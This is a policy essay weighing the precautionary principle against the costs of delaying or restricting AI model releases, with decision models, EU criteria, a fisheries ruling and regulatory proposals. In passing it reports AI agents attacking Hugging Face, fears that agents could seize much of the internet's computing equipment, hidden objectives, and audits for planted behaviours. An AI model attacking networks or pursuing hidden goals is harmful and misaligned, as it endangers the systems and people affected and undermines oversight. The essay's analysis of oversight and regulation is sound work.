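In his 2015 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel applies the same rule to a precaution as to the threat it addresses. A regulator who would restrict a model because it plausibly threatens 10,000 deaths cannot consistently recommend the restriction if it also plausibly threatens 10,000 deaths. Among the measures that pass this test, Steel prefers the least costly.

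Suppose that holding back a model for a year would plausibly delay a treatment that saves 20,000 people a year. The restriction then fails, because the delay itself meets the regulator's threshold for harm. She could raise the threshold to a million deaths, which an epidemic might reach but the delay would not. Or she could restrict public access while letting medical laboratories keep using the model, which would avoid most of the delay.

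Steel's test is more useful than a general reminder that precautions have downsides, because it helps a regulator find a better measure. But she could keep adjusting the threshold until her favourite measure passed, so she should set the threshold before comparing the measures.

The test also makes the argument from rivals harder to abuse. A company that says its caution would let a reckless competitor cause a catastrophe should support that claim with evidence as good as that required for the original threat. At a minimum, it should show that the competitor is close behind and less careful.

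### Ruin

Nassim Taleb and four co-authors proposed in 2014 to reserve the principle for ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and that nobody can undo, such as human extinction. Their main reason is that small risks of ruin add up. If each release of a model has an independent probability *p* of causing ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.05%, the chance of ruin is about 5% after 100 releases and 39% after 1,000. The benefits of the earlier releases cannot make up for ruin, because nobody would be left to enjoy them.

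This gives a regulator a way to choose between a delayed cure and a possible extinction. The delay is terrible for the people who die waiting, but researchers can continue the next year. But the argument covers few cases. Taleb and his co-authors left out nuclear power stations because accidents do mostly local damage, but they included genetically modified crops. Their critics objected that a theoretical route to ruin is easy to describe but hard to test. An argument that AI could cause ruin would likewise need a minimum of evidence, and it would not cover most cyber attacks.

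Since *n* includes every company's releases, one careful company can reduce the total risk only a little. The ruin argument therefore supports a common rule more strongly than it supports one company holding back alone.

### Peterson's proof

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that no version of the precautionary principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. Under the version central to his proof, if two options could have equally bad fatal outcomes, people should choose the one less likely to have a fatal outcome. He proved that nobody can follow this rule and also meet three requirements of rational choice. Roughly, these are that people can rank all the options in a consistent order, that they prefer an option that is better whatever happens, and that some small change in the chance of a fatal outcome can always exactly offset a change in the other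 outcomes.

Two hypothetical plans illustrate the conflict. Plan A has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe and no medical benefit. Plan B has a 1.01 in a million chance and cures a common cancer. Peterson's precautionary rule requires choosing Plan A, however small the difference in danger. But the offsetting requirement implies that a large enough benefit can make up for some small difference.

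Both steps depend on assumptions that a defender of precaution can reject. Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in 2017 that Peterson had misdescribed the principle, treated uncertainty too narrowly, and assumed too readily that people can trade any outcome against any other. The official texts support the first objection, since most let people weigh costs instead of ranking options by the chance of death alone.

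Peterson's proof is therefore a strong objection to giving up a cancer cure to reduce a risk by one in a hundred million, but it has little force against a regulator who uses the principle to decide when to act and then weighs the drawbacks of each measure. If a rival's release makes a catastrophe equally likely under both plans, even Peterson's strict rule favors neither, and the choice can be based on the medical benefits.

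### What the European Commission asks of a measure

The European Commission sets six requirements for precautionary measures, most of which concern costs and fairness. One is proportionality, which means authorities should look for less restrictive measures that give equivalent protection, such as tighter controls or provisional limits. The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. A regulator should ask whether limiting access to an AI model would protect people as well as banning it would.

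Under the Commission's rule on non-discrimination, authorities should not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without objective grounds. A rule based only on a model's unexplained workings would have trouble meeting this requirement, since it would apply equally to a menu translator and an agent that can break into networks. Regulators also should not treat a model more strictly because of its country of origin if the danger is the same.

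Consistency means measures should resemble those in similar areas where scientists have all the data. Governments already let approved laboratories work with dangerous pathogens under supervision, so they could apply similar checks to customers who want access to a model's full biological abilities.

When authorities compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, they should consider the short term, the long term and what the public will accept. The Commission gives health more weight than economic interests. Sunstein objects that a very slight improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense. Giving priority to health also does not settle whether to release a model that speeds up medical research, because either releasing or delaying it could harm people's health.

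Authorities must also review their measures as the science develops. The Commission ties a measure's duration to scientific knowledge, not to a fixed date, so a restriction based on a model's unexplained workings could last for many years. A regulator can reduce this risk by scheduling reviews in advance and by making someone responsible for producing the missing evidence, for example by requiring the developer to report what it learns from its first customers.

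### The sandeel ruling

A dispute over sandeel fishing shows how a measure with good scientific support can fail on proportionality. On 26 March 2024 the United Kingdom banned fishing for sandeels, small fish that many seabirds eat, in English waters of the North Sea and all Scottish waters to protect vulnerable seabirds and the wider marine environment. The European Union, whose boats lost access, argued that the ban broke its post-Brexit trade agreement with the UK.

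According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025), three arbitrators decided the case unanimously on 28 April 2025. They rejected the European Union's claims that the ban was discriminatory and lacked a basis in the best available scientific advice. They found a failure to consider proportionality in the English decision but not in the Scottish one.

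The UK government's *Sandeel advice May 2025* (2025) explains that the trade agreement gave each side full access to fish in the other's waters during an adjustment period that lasted until 30 June 2026. In their interim report, quoted in a document in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's case file, the arbitrators found that none of the English decision papers had mentioned this period. They thought the British officials should have weighed these access rights separately from the ban's social and economic effects.

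The ruling suggests that a regulator with good evidence of a threat must still consider everyone whose rights a measure affects, although it applied a particular treaty and does not bind AI regulators. The English ban failed because officials' reasoning had omissions, which they could have corrected without new scientific evidence. A regulator who suspends an AI model should therefore cover in her written reasons the hospitals that rely on it and any treaty commitments to foreign customers.

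### When waiting is worth the cost

A delay can be proportionate if it gives people time to find a serious flaw. Suppose a company can release a model now or spend several months on a better test. As before, *G* is the benefit of release, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe and *p* is the probability that release causes one. Let *c* be the cost of the delay and *d* the probability that the new test catches a model that would cause a catastrophe. Assume for now that the test never raises a false alarm.

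With probability *p* × *d*, the test catches a flawed model, and the company keeps it back. Society then avoids the loss *L* but also gives up the benefit *G*. In every other case, the company releases the model as it would have done anyway. Waiting is therefore better than immediate release if

*p* × *d* × (*L* − *G*) > *c*.

With the invented values *G* = $10 billion, *L* = $10 trillion, *p* = 0.05% and *c* = $2 billion, a perfect test would save about $5 billion on average. A test therefore has to catch at least about 40% of flawed models to justify the delay.

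| Chance that the test catches a flawed model | Average saving from the test | Average result of waiting, compared with immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | Loss of $2 billion |
| 20% | $1 billion | Loss of $1 billion |
| 40% | $2 billion | About even |
| 60% | $3 billion | Gain of $1 billion |
| 90% | $4.5 billion | Gain of $2.5 billion |

The probability of catastrophe in this example is half of the 0.1% limit, *G* / *L*, so immediate release would be worthwhile on average, but waiting for a good test can still be better. If the probability were only 0.01%, even a perfect test would save just $1 billion, too little to justify the delay. At 0.2%, immediate release would be a mistake, so the company should compare waiting with never releasing the model. Waiting would be the better choice only if the test caught more than about 60% of flawed models.

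False alarms raise the share of flawed models that the test has to catch. If the test wrongly flags 5% of sound models as flawed, society loses another $500 million on average, and the required share rises from 40% to about 50%.

In this calculation, delay has no benefit unless it improves detection. More tests of a kind the model already recognises might catch almost none of the remaining flaws, however long they took. A new way of examining the model's internal activity might catch many more. With the best tool in the *AuditBench* experiments, an agent found planted behaviours 58% of the time. That rate would be enough here, but nobody knows the rate for flaws that arise naturally.

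A delay can also help if people use it to prepare. Ball describes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* how Anthropic kept its model Mythos from general release because of its hacking abilities, while companies including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase joined an effort to repair the weaknesses Mythos had found. If such repairs halved the cost of a catastrophe in the example above, they would save $2.5 billion on average, making the delay worthwhile even without a better test.

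Lost medical benefits can make delay the worse choice. If the regulator values each life at $10 million, a delay that leads to 2,000 deaths costs $20 billion, far more than the test could save. But she may be able to let medical researchers use the model during the delay. If this limited access cut the cost of waiting from $2 billion to $500 million, a test that caught only about 10% of flawed models would be enough to justify the delay.

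Delaying a release is less valuable when a rival may release a similar model, because the catastrophe may happen anyway. If there is a 50% chance that a rival's model would cause the same catastrophe even if the first company holds its model back, the test has to catch about 80% of flawed models to justify the delay. If that chance is above about 60%, even a perfect test does not justify it. This argument is strongest for misuse, since a rival's equally capable model would help the same attackers. It is weaker for hidden objectives, because one company's training may produce an objective that another company's does not.

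### From monitoring to suspension

Sunstein suggests that the response should grow with the evidence, from further research to public warnings and then regulation. The main measures for AI models can be ranked similarly, starting with the least burdensome.

| Measure | Main cost | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Staff, computing power and some loss of users' privacy | Reveals misuse and unexpected behaviour | May come too late to prevent serious harm |
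| Embedded evaluators | Access to the company's secrets | Shows whether a company follows its safety practices | Evaluators still cannot explain the model |
| Limited access | Lost sales and fewer people who benefit | Keeps most attackers out while testing continues | An approved user may misuse the model |
| No release of weights | Less independent research and use | Keeps withdrawal possible | Thieves may copy the weights |
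| Suspension | Loss of nearly all outside benefits | Stops further use of a hosted model | Cannot undo earlier harm |

The ranking is approximate, because the burden depends on the company. A ban on releasing weights would barely affect a company that sells only hosted access, but it could destroy the business of one that publishes all its models. Measures can also make each other more useful. A company learns more from monitoring if its customers are few and known, and it can act on what it learns only if it has kept the weights private.

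Embedded evaluators are the newest measure on the list. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea at once, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

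The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise but finds that neither company is giving evaluators the full access an employee has. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and such access is expensive and inconvenient. These are fair reasons for some limits, but companies should publish what evaluators could not see. Otherwise, outsiders might assume the evaluators had checked everything.

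### Strict liability

A government could also let companies release their models but make them pay for any harm the models cause. A victim suing for negligence usually has to show that the company did not take reasonable care, but strict liability removes that requirement. American courts apply strict liability to activities that remain seriously dangerous despite reasonable care, such as blasting with dynamite.

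In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI should be classed as ultrahazardous because developers cannot fully remove the danger to computer systems. A court might hold the hosting company and the user jointly liable, so a victim could recover the whole loss from either. Judges would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months.

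This is an attractive approach to unexplained models because a hospital would have to show that a model caused its loss, but not what the developer should have done differently. The developer would also have a reason to study its model, since it would pay for faults that nobody had found.

Porcaro admits that the existing doctrine is an imperfect fit. Courts have traditionally applied it to the risk of injury and property damage, while a cyber attack may cause only financial loss or stolen data. Amodei would keep fault-based liability and add regulation, according to the passages that thezvi quotes. Strict liability could discourage a small company from offering a useful model even if it had taken every sensible precaution.

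Strict liability, like the European rules on product liability, fails in the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion could pay at most 1% of a $10 trillion loss, and no insurer could cover the rest. But strict liability is a good alternative to restrictions when the harms are limited and reversible.

### How fast should companies and regulators move?

People who agree that frontier models need some safeguards still disagree about whether to slow development. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) wants companies to adopt safety practices quickly and improve them through use. He argues that because mature risk management could take decades to develop, it makes little sense either to stop AI development or to leave it unregulated in the meantime.

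His main example is the if-then commitment, in which a company promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. He compares early commitments to the first basic version of a product, which a company releases to learn its flaws. Critics should therefore worry less about weak justifications than about whether the company revises its policy often and resolves the open questions it has listed.

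Karnofsky applies the phrase "early release and iteration" to safety practices, not to dangerous models. A company can correct a bad monitoring rule, but it cannot take back a model's weights once it has released them. Frequent revision is also a poor measure of progress by itself, because a company could weaken its policy with each change.

Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, accepts that leaving the industry alone is unlikely to work but opposes licensing modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's. He doubts that one agency could deal with all the risks of a technology with so many uses. He also fears that AI companies and groups opposed to AI would put political pressure on it. He prefers national transparency rules, government tests for risks to national security, and a network of private organisations that check companies' claims about their safeguards.

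His point about scope is a good argument against licensing every use of AI. It is weaker against licensing only a few models with specific dangerous abilities, because the agency would not have to judge everything else those models can do. Private verifiers have a conflict of interest if the companies they check choose and pay them.

In his September essay, Amodei went further than either of them and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July attack is weak evidence for a forecast of harm on that scale, but he was right to ask what would have happened if the agents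 had been more capable.

He proposed embedded evaluators first, then common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists better testing and interpretability among the ways he would use the time. These plans are the strongest part of his case, since the value of a delay depends on what people learn during it.

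In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) but still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his plan would let the government block unsafe models and might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using powerful new models to develop their successors. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. A fixed wait is easy to enforce, but it will achieve little if evaluators spend it repeating tests that the model recognises.

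Some critics want much stronger measures. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause binding every country and company. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a serious objection to a pause by American companies alone, but not to an enforceable pause that all the relevant developers observed.

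In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting him set the pace. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it could benefit from a slowdown that preserved its lead. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic design the rules alone, but it does not show that a slower pace would be a mistake. The objection is also weaker against the November plan, which would let the government block Anthropic's own models.
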